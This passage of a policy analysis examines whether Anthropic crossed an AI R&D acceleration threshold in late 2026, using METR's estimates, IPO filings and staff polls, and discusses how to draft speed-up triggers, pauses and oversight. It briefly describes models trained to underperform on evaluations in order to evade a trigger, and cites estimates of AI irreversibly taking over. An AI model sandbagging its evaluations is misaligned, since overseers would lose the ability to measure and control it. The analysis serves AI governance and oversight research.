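Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's central estimates do not meet every condition in Anthropic's July 2026 policy:

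| Condition | Evidence for October 2026 | Met on observed progress? |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly | 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Narrowly missed, if that period counts as one before significant AI contributions |
| At least twice the pace expected today without significant AI contributions | Capability multiplier of about 1.6 to 1.8, calculated from the 80% share | Probably not |
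| Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling | About 80% of the speed-up attributed to AI | Yes |
| Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | No significant bottleneck found for the next 12 months | Probably |

Part of the dispute is about the baseline. If AI was already contributing significantly to Anthropic's research in 2024 and 2025, the policy requires a comparison with an earlier period. Anthropic's progress was probably slower in that earlier period, as the industry's was, so the observed speed-up would be greater than 1.9 and could easily exceed 2. Anthropic has not specified when AI's contributions became significant, so each side can choose the period that suits its case.

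The policy also lets Anthropic act on progress that it expects. If AI's share of the speed-up stays at 80%, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.2 to 2.7 times its old pace before the capability multiplier reached 2. That is within METR's range, and METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra's conclusion is therefore stronger as a judgment about expected progress than about progress already made. On observed progress alone, the evidence in November was too uncertain to confirm or reject it.

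Fable 5.2's score weakens the case that AI was not speeding up progress at all. Before November, skeptics could point out that Anthropic's public models had improved at a steady pace apart from one jump, at Mythos. They can still argue that the acceleration is limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and METR accepts that it may be. If so, Anthropic's research might not speed up much further, because researchers also have to do the messier work of deciding what to study and interpreting unclear results.

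### Three filings in three weeks

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work, so it had to describe the same facts to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

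On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the statement about its current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

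The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. The determination is still hard to assess because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

Anthropic had reasons to slant its account to investors in either direction. The November 10 amendment also set a price range that valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Evidence of fast progress helps justify that price, while a safety threshold suggests future delays and costs. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the filing is probably more careful than a blog post or a staff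 poll.

If the July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR considered plausible, Anthropic recognized it almost four months late. At twice the old pace, about eight months' worth of progress could happen in that time. Acting on forecasts is meant to prevent such delays, but Anthropic made its forecast only after METR had measured a speed-up close to 2.

### What Anthropic did next

On November 5, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood relative to the threshold. Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it would soon publish more on trends in acceleration. It is unclear whether Anthropic had released the report by early December.

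On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced new measures in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

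Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the postponement, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had also told investors on October 26 that it had recently delayed a training run by more than a month. It decided on that delay before determining that it had met the threshold, so the threshold probably did not cause the delay.

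The 14-day rule would barely slow Anthropic down. Suppose the company finishes a new frontier model every two months, and each one makes algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast as the one before. For two weeks, researchers would work with the older model and lose a little over two days of progress, about 4% of each cycle. The rule could still be useful if Anthropic uses the two weeks to test the new model before its researchers rely on it. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

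The postponed training run will also make the speed-up harder to measure. If a year's worth of progress shows up in benchmark results six weeks late, a speed-up of 1.9 will look like about 1.7, even if AI is helping Anthropic's researchers as much as before.

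## Choosing between the multiplier and AI's share of research work

While METR was examining Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research AI was doing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The multiplier is a better guide than such a share for detecting self-sustaining acceleration because it measures speed directly, but its size at any one moment matters less than how quickly it rises as models improve. Shares are easier to collect and some change sooner, but most, unlike AI's share of research spending, can't be converted into a speed.

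### When better AI speeds up the making of better AI

Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining if, with staff and compute held fixed, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the absolute yearly gain in efficiency by more than 1%. Suppose algorithms with an efficiency of 100 gain 50 a year, or 50%. If the gain rises in proportion, to 100 a year at an efficiency of 200, growth stays at 50%. If the gain rises only to 80, growth slows to 40%. If it rises to 120, growth increases to 60% and will keep increasing for as long as the condition holds.

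Each advance in algorithms leaves fewer easy improvements to find, which makes further progress harder. This effect has dominated in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required more and more research. But better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find the next improvements.

Even if AI did 100% of the research work, that would not prove that acceleration sustains itself. Progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, or if a shortage of chips or data held it back. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

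The algorithmic multiplier makes the condition easier to see. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return to research of 1, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The table shows roughly how long each doubling would take at a company with fixed staff and chips, if the first doubling would take 12 months without AI.

| Algorithmic multiplier | Months for the first doubling | Months for the second | Months for the third |
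|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (stays at 1) | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Stays at 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Doubles each time (2, 4, 8) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Triples each time (2, 6, 18) | 6 | 4 | 2.7 |

A multiplier that stays at 2 halves the time to every milestone, but the gaps between milestones still keep growing. Real companies do add staff and chips, which can keep the pace up, but the pace then depends on those additions rather than on AI. Acceleration sustains itself only if the multiplier more than doubles each time algorithmic efficiency doubles.

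During the first doubling, a company whose multiplier will stay at 2 looks exactly like one whose multiplier is about to triple. Both would reach a threshold of 2, although only the second is heading for runaway progress.

### How close the loop is to feeding itself

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues express it in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Judging from past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. The multiplier therefore has to double within a 4.5-point gain, which means each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made its research about 15% more productive.

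Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but appears to be getting stronger.

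The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on staff estimates that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely inflated, and those estimates were for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also measures the uplift to researchers rather than to research effort as a whole. If staff and experiment compute matter equally, a fourfold uplift to researchers only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4% per point. But an average over more than a year can hide a steep recent rise.

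The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It would be only 8% with a return to research of 1.9, the top of the central estimates for subfields of AI, and 19% with a return of 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort triples every year, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute running its coding assistants suggests that effort now grows much faster. If so, the return would be lower and the threshold higher, unless algorithms are also improving much faster.

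Their calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which can be used to train better models. If this loop is strong, progress could accelerate even though each point of capability adds less than 15% to research productivity.

The condition could also be met once and then stop holding, because AI may cause only a temporary growth spurt, for example by improving some parts of training and not others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, training would still cost half as much as before.

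The 9% speed-up per point leaves out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, this skill doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, or rose about 16% per point. If it makes a company's chips 16% more productive per point while staff get 9% faster, and chips and staff matter equally, research effort rises by about 12% per point, which is close to the threshold.

Anthropic's measured speed-up implies a much lower figure. If compute accounts for half of progress, the capability multiplier of 1.6 to 1.8 calculated from METR's estimates corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.2 to 2.6. Anthropic's best public model gained 24 points in the year to November 2026. Even if AI contributed nothing at the start of that year, so that the algorithmic multiplier rose from 1 to 2.6, it grew by only about 4% a point. The top of METR's interval, a 2.8-fold speed-up, gives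 between 6% and 7% a point if all of it is credited to AI.

This measure includes every way AI helped, so it is the better evidence about the past year, though the 12% may be more informative about the next one. AI adds little if it chooses experiments worse than a company's own researchers do, and the best models have only recently caught up with the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. So AI could be speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal, as METR concluded, without the acceleration being self-sustaining.

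### Measuring growth in the multiplier

A company can have a low multiplier and a strong feedback loop. If its algorithmic multiplier rises from 1.1 to 2.1 while its models gain four ECI points, research productivity has risen by about 17% a point, enough to meet the condition. A company whose multiplier rises from 3 to 3.3 over the same four points does faster research throughout, but it is further from self-sustaining acceleration because its productivity rises by only 2.4% a point.

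Growth in the multiplier is hard to calculate because it takes two estimates, and each is uncertain. METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8 after a full year of data. Two such estimates made three months apart could not show whether the multiplier had risen by 10% or doubled.

Repeating a measurement with the same method helps because constant biases cancel. In Anthropic's staff polls, the reported gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October 2026. If staff and chips matter equally, doubling the gain raises research effort by about 41%. That would meet the 15% condition only if the newer model scored no more than about two points higher. Among Anthropic's public models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than 11 points higher in November than Fable 5 had in June. The polls also suggest a loop well short of sustaining itself, even though a twelvefold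 gain sounds large.

Only one of Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures of the same runs showed an acceleration, so an assessor who switched measures between two readings could make an acceleration appear or disappear. The company should therefore choose its method in advance and keep using it, even if a better one comes along.

### Where shares go wrong

AI's share of research work can rise without research speeding up. In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic describes how Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes count toward AI's share, but Anthropic says staff use Claude for work of this kind that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so the fixes may not have made the next model arrive any sooner.

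Speeding up some tasks also moves the delay to others. Anthropic reports that as staff produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. AI's share of the code can then keep rising while the review queue grows and the pace of research stays the same.

A share also can't exceed 100%. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, so its share can grow by at most another quarter, however much research speeds up. A fall from 10% to 1% in the share that people still write might matter a lot, but Anthropic can't measure that share precisely enough to track it. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, and its method for attributing merged lines has gaps. Some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude are auto-generated rather than written by people.

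How people divide up the work matters even more. Suppose a project takes a researcher 60 hours without AI, of which she spends 10 choosing an experiment, 40 writing code and 10 interpreting the results. If AI takes over the coding, its share of the work is 100% measured by code written, 67% by the original hours and 33% by stages completed. If a manager splits the coding into eight tasks and counts the other two stages as one task each, AI does 80% of the tasks. In every case the researcher finishes the project three times as fast, which amounts to a capability multiplier of about 1.4 if chips are as scarce as before.

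A trigger based on AI's share of research work has the same ambiguity. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI systems "substantially" automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic rates its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

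If "substantially automate" means AL4, Anthropic was at 26% in August, about halfway to the trigger. If it means AL3 or higher, Anthropic was above 90% and had passed the trigger long before. These readings give results that differ by more than most estimates of the multiplier do.

### What shares measure better

A company can calculate AI's share of research work from its own records, without having to estimate how its staff would have worked if they had no AI. Its logs show how many lines of code an AI tool wrote and how long agents ran. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had run for less time in total than people had worked. A company can update these figures every week, whereas it takes about five months to detect a doubling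 in the pace of capability progress from public benchmark scores.

Shares can also cover work that benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI points out that the tests behind METR's time horizon miss many of the tasks and complexities of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using an Epoch AI taxonomy that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

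This breakdown is more informative than a total because it indicates where people still slow the work down. If agents began to do much of the planning, an assessor would have reason to expect a rise in the multiplier, even before benchmark scores showed it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, so researchers had not yet handed over most longer work.

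Shares also measure how closely people supervise the research, which matters apart from speed. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 a week reached a person. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI and still progress at the old pace because it lacked chips. Its multiplier would not rise, but people would understand much less about how the next model was made. A trigger meant to protect human oversight should therefore use a share.

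However, measuring the share of work that AI does at a level such as "leads" requires judgment. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the model that rated the August records was newer than the one that rated the February records, the change of rater could explain part of the rise. Outsiders could check this by having people rate a sample of the same records.

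### Both measures in 2026

| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: AI R&D work that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Anthropic: pace of capability progress (METR's estimate) | 1, March 2024 to October 2025 | About 1.9, since October 2025 |
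| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic gave some early warning of faster AI progress. It was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, before the speed-up that METR dates from October of that year. The share of work that Claude leads was still under 1% in February 2026, four months after the speed-up began, so a trigger set at 10% would have come too late to warn of it. However, something other than AI may have started the speed-up, so it is unclear how far this share lagged behind AI's own contribution.

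The share of work that Claude leads grew at least 26-fold in six months, while the published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up stayed between about 1.5 and 2. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures on Claude's share the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They show that Anthropic's staff delegate far more than before, but not how much time this saves. The assistance that staff described to METR mostly counts as collaboration on Anthropic's scale. The share of work at that level or above had already passed 90%, so it could hardly rise further.

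People have tried to convert AI's share of research work into a speed-up. On Davidson's 2023 guesses, automating 26% of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D would make progress about 1.45 times as fast. The algorithmic multiplier implied by METR's assessment two months later is 2.2 to 2.6. Davidson's share counts the work that AI *could* do, not the work it leads, so the gap doesn't show that his guess was wrong. A company can convert a share into a speed-up only if it measures the kind of share that the formula uses.

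OpenAI's figures can't settle the matter, because OpenAI published them without an estimate of how fast its models were improving. It warned that overall progress likely wouldn't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for instance, but OpenAI also had far more chips than in 2025, and its figures don't separate the effect of the extra chips from the effect of AI.

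The Anthropic comparison is limited too. It covers one company, with two readings of the "leads" share and a speed-up averaged over a year. The speed-up comes from benchmarks made up largely of easily graded tasks, whereas the index covers research work of all kinds. No company is known to have reached self-sustaining acceleration, so nobody can test which measure would have given earlier warning of it. The case for the multiplier is theoretical. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns the multiplier's growth and does not include the fraction of code or tasks that AI does.

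### AI's share of research spending

Spending on AI labor does have a place in the theory. Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on running AI assistants, and a new model makes those assistants 20% more effective. Research effort then rises by about 8%, which is 40% of 20%. Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning as an alternative to measuring staff productivity:

gain in research effort per ECI point = (share of research spending that goes to running AI) × (gain in AI's effectiveness per ECI point)

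They cite older estimates that imply one more point makes AI labor about 15% to 30% more effective. To reach the required 15%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the higher estimate is right, and all of it if the lower one is. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported that researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using more than $7,000 of computation a day at customer prices. That is about $1.75 million over 250 working days, though running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges.

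A share of spending avoids some problems with other shares. Splitting one task into eight doesn't change what it costs, and the company's accountants already record spending, so an auditor could check the figures. A share of spending also makes it explicit how the share converts to speed. If it rises from 10% to 30% while each new model improves AI labor by as much as before, the loop has become three times as strong.

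The method assumes that the company divides its money so that the last dollar spent on AI achieves as much as the last dollar spent on staff or experiments. Companies still learning how to use agents may spend far too much or too little on them. An inexpensive model could also greatly improve a company's choice of experiments, speeding up research long before it took up much of the budget. An assessor who looked only at spending would miss the speed-up.

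## Writing a trigger based on the multiplier

Better data would have settled only part of the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by November 2026. The rest was about the threshold's wording, such as which period counts as the baseline and whether a forecast is enough to cross it. These questions are easier to settle before anyone knows which side each answer will favor.

### What to measure, and against what

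A trigger can be based on the capability multiplier, which isolates AI's contribution, or on the observed speed-up, which also includes other causes. The observed speed-up is easier to enforce because it requires only test scores and each model's completion date. It also fits one of the main reasons for a pause. Faster progress leaves people less time to test and secure each model before a stronger one arrives, whether the cause is AI or a rush of new chips.

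A trigger that counts only the speed-up caused by AI gives a company a reason to understate how much its AI tools helped. If AI caused all of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up, the capability multiplier was 1.9. If AI caused half of it, the multiplier was about 1.3, and outsiders can't tell which figure is right. A drafter could instead use the observed speed-up and presume that AI caused it unless the company shows otherwise. To do that, the company would have to open its records on chips and hiring.

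The right threshold depends on whether the rule measures algorithmic progress or capability progress. Davidson's danger level is a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress, which is only a twofold speed-up in capability progress for a developer that gets half its progress from compute. For that developer, a rule that triggers when capability progress is "twice as fast" would trigger only at Davidson's danger level, leaving no safety margin.

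The safest baseline is a published rate, such as 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because nobody can reinterpret it later. The rule should require assessors to rescore the old models whenever the index changes. A baseline that moves with the company's recent record is much worse. If progress gets 40% faster every year, comparing each year with the last always gives a multiplier of 1.4, even though after three years progress is 2.7 times as fast as it was at the start.

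### Deciding on an uncertain estimate

METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 would be met if the trigger used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate or the lower end.

| Figure that must reach 2 | Result for Anthropic | Central estimate needed, if the interval keeps its proportions | Effect of a wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|
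| Lower bound (1.5) | No trigger | 2.5 | Trigger comes later |
| Central estimate (1.9) | No trigger | 2.0 | None |
| Upper bound (2.8) | Trigger | 1.4 | Trigger comes sooner |

The last column matters because the company controls most of the data. If the trigger requires the lower bound to reach 2, the company benefits from keeping its assessors poorly informed, since poor data widen the interval. If the upper bound reaching 2 is enough, the company benefits from helping them narrow the interval.

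Each rule also implies a judgment about the cost of errors. Acting is the better choice when

p × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability that the company has crossed the threshold. If we treat METR's interval as a probability distribution, with equal chances above and below 1.9, p is about 0.4. Acting is then worthwhile if a missed crossing costs more than 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. Waiting for the lower bound means demanding a probability of 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm costs 39 times as much as a missed crossing. Acting on the upper bound implies the reverse ratio.

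A false alarm costs revenue, delays useful products and uses up some of a country's lead over its rivals. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. On that estimate, the United States could mistakenly pause for a month several times and still be ahead, but one mistaken year-long pause would use up roughly its whole lead.

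Missing a crossing adds risk because people act some months too late, and they disagree enormously about how much. In its worked example, AI Futures Project assumes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over if companies move at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts, and about 40% with careful regulation. These figures are judgments, but someone who thought the difference was even a tenth as large would probably accept a few unnecessary one-month pauses to avoid the extra risk.

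The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the trigger requires, so a drafter can attach light obligations to weak evidence and heavier ones to strong evidence. The company might have to admit outside assessors and give them full data when the upper bound reaches 2, stop using its newest models for research when the central estimate does, and stop training stronger models when the lower bound does. In November, Anthropic would have faced only the first of these obligations, because its central estimate was 0.1 below 2.

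Drafters should also avoid adding the same safety margin twice. If the threshold is set at 2 because the real danger starts at 3, also triggering on the upper bound of the estimate would start a pause at a measured speed-up of only 1.4.

### What waiting costs

Requiring firm evidence gives the developer time to accelerate further. For example, if the part of the multiplier above 1 doubles every five months, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding uplift, a multiplier of 2 grows to 1 + 2^(6/5), or about 3.3, in six months.

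| Months after the multiplier reaches 2 | Multiplier | Progress made since, in months at the pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 43 |

Overall progress may accelerate more slowly than coding. If the doubling took ten months, the multiplier would be 2.5 after six months.

Anthropic's staff polls are weak evidence, but they suggest that a five-month doubling time is not an extreme assumption. Staff reported an uplift of about 6 with Claude Mythos 5 and 12 in October. If labor and compute matter equally, and compute supplies half of progress, these correspond to capability multipliers of 1.7 and 2.2. If the polls were about four months apart, the part of the multiplier above 1 was doubling roughly every five months.

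Delays of six months or more are realistic, because a trend shows only after several models, and a developer that finishes a frontier model every two months takes six months to produce three. If an eleven-week assessment, as long as METR's, started only then, the multiplier would be above 4 by the time the assessment ended.

Requiring the speed-up to last has the same effect. Davidson's test is met when three years of progress at the old pace occur within 18 months. On the path in the table, that happens about seven months after the pace doubles, when progress is already 3.7 times as fast as it was originally. Averaging over one year instead shortens the delay to about five months, when progress is about 3.1 times as fast. A shorter window detects a real acceleration sooner, but one strong model can more easily cause a false trigger.

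A drafter can allow for the delay by setting a lower trigger. With a six-month delay, the trigger has to be about 1.9 to stop a developer before its multiplier reaches 3, and about 1.4 to stop one before its multiplier reaches 2. Noise or a single new training method could produce a measured multiplier of 1.4.

The alternative is to let forecasts count, as Anthropic did when it told investors in November that it had met its threshold. Forecasts give earlier warning, and outsiders could check them afterward if the company had to give its evaluators a written prediction of each model's score before training began. Anthropic has already shown METR its forecasts for a future model, so this seems workable. A forecast should be able to trigger obligations, but a low forecast should never cancel obligations triggered by a speed-up that assessors have measured.

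### Ways around a trigger

Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, a company can avoid the trigger without slowing down by claiming that AI's contributions became significant later, which raises the pace needed to set it off. On the industry's ECI scores, using the faster period after April 2024 as the baseline would nearly double that pace.

Leaving out unreleased models has a smaller effect, about 0.2 for Anthropic, but in a close case it can determine whether the trigger is met. If a rule counts models only once training is complete, a company could keep a model out of the count by continuing to train it while its researchers use it. It would be better to count a model from the day staff first use it for research.

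A company might also train its models to do badly on purpose when evaluators test their research skills. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks and having AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it taught the models to underperform. This requires deep access, so a company that can refuse access can also hide the cheating.

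The simplest way for a company to evade the trigger is to keep the evidence secret, and it can have legitimate reasons for doing so. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain METR's full report. Anthropic's objection to publishing the evidence would not apply if a regulator could see it in confidence. A rule could also require assessors to use the upper bound whenever a company withholds data they have asked for.

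The hardest problem is that a slowdown can lower the observed speed-up without reducing the company's ability to accelerate. Suppose AI triples algorithmic progress at the company that gains 10 units a year from compute and 10 from algorithms without AI. It now gains 40 units a year, an observed speed-up of 2. If it cuts the chips for experiments to a quarter, algorithmic progress halves to 15 units and the observed speed-up falls to 1.25, but the company could return to its old pace in a day by restoring the chips.

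Waiting can increase that ability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose compute quadruples every year. After a one-year pause, the developer could repeat its original full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it used half again, its research would run twice as fast as before the pause. A company should therefore not be able to end its obligation by showing that its progress has slowed.

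### Combining early warnings with a speed limit

A speed-up is a late signal, so several proposals add a measure that can give earlier warning. Davidson's proposal adds a test of AI's research skills, and either the speed-up or the test result is enough to trigger a pause.

Requiring both of two tests, rather than either one, reduces false alarms but misses more real crossings. Suppose each of two independent tests detects 70% of real crossings and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If either test is enough, assessors catch 91% of crossings and have false alarms 19% of the time. If they need both, they catch 49% and have false alarms 1% of the time. Anthropic's July wording requires four conditions at once. If assessors recognized each true condition 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would recognize all four only 41% of the time.

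"Either" is the better rule if the early warning places only a small burden on the company. For example, a company could be required to commission an outside estimate of its multiplier if AI leads a growing share of its research or does well on a test of research skill. The company would face restrictions only if that estimate was high enough. This would also help detect a growing dependence on AI that the observed speed-up misses because of a chip shortage.

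AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin at about the time when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. But the group warns against just waiting for the milestone, because the government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones. The same could happen with a multiplier, which people can dispute for longer than they can dispute the milestone.

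### Who estimates, and who decides

A company's own estimate is not enough, as METR's criticisms of Anthropic's two risk reports showed. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. That helps, but Anthropic still makes the final decision.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could produce estimates continuously instead of once a year. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants every frontier company to accept such evaluators and that he compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

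One team's estimate still depends on its judgment. AI Futures Project proposes a legal cap on risk and would estimate the risk with a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. The same method would work for a multiplier. The group also points out that a government would find it harder to target a company it dislikes with rules about measurable quantities, such as compute, than with rules based on expert judgment. That is another reason to base the trigger on the observed speed-up, which assessors can calculate from scores, and to use judgment mainly to decide what caused it.

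Proposals differ more over who should be able to stop a company. Amodei wants a qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to set capability thresholds, and regulators to be able to block training or deployment when safety measures have not kept up. He gives no values for the thresholds. The think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and wants it to write guidelines on managing rapid gains in capability. A treaty proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would apply above a set amount of training compute, which is easier to verify than a speed-up but doesn't rise when better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute.

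### What the trigger requires, and when it ends

The AI Futures Project describes four measures a government could impose, and Gan works out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each.

| Measure | What a regulator has to observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Companies can prepare training data for later |
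| Compute minimums, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies classify their compute | Most of the delay comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models researchers use | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| A cap on risk, such as 1% a month for each company | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Companies will press the assessors for low estimates |

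The age limit suits a multiplier trigger best, because it reduces AI's contribution directly. If the part of the multiplier above 1 doubles every five months, a nine-month limit would at first lower a multiplier of 2 to about 1.3. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lower it to about 1.7, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would leave it above 1.9. The age limit also adjusts itself, because it holds a company back more when models improve faster.

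IFP proposes that policymakers first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. Once a company passed that level, policymakers would encourage it to move staff and compute into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. IFP stresses that AI capabilities might still improve much faster under this approach than they do today, so a trigger could limit acceleration without returning companies to their old pace.

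The rule also has to specify whether the obligation ends by default or continues until some condition is met. Amodei's waiting period would expire unless an agency extended it. Under *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an earlier proposal based on tests for dangerous capabilities, developers would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The choice matters because the evidence will often be inconclusive, and a company could then proceed only if the restrictions lapse by default.

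A safety condition could hold a company back for a long time. In Gan's scenario, which uses risk figures from AI Futures Project, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would need about 17 months to learn how to keep its strongest model under a risk cap of about 1% a month. The scenario allows 30 months in total before a rival could take the lead. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, that research alone would take 34 months, and the government could not keep both the safety cap and the lead. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so a drafter who promises both a safety standard and an end date can't be sure of keeping both promises.

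A short fixed term that an agency can renew is a reasonable compromise. At each renewal, the agency should assess what the company could do if it returned to full speed, and whether its security and testing are ready for that. The slower pace during the restriction is not evidence of either.

### Would companies and governments obey?

Many people doubt that a company would follow such a rule once doing so required a large sacrifice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing its competitors. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's latest measures, including the postponed training run, as experiments, not permanent commitments. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei defends the company by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its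 lead for its mission. That record is some evidence of good faith, but obeying a trigger during a close race could require giving up far more.

Amodei says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants the law to require compliance, as it does in aviation. Punto Informatico thinks such a law may have a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but notes that Donald Trump could veto it.

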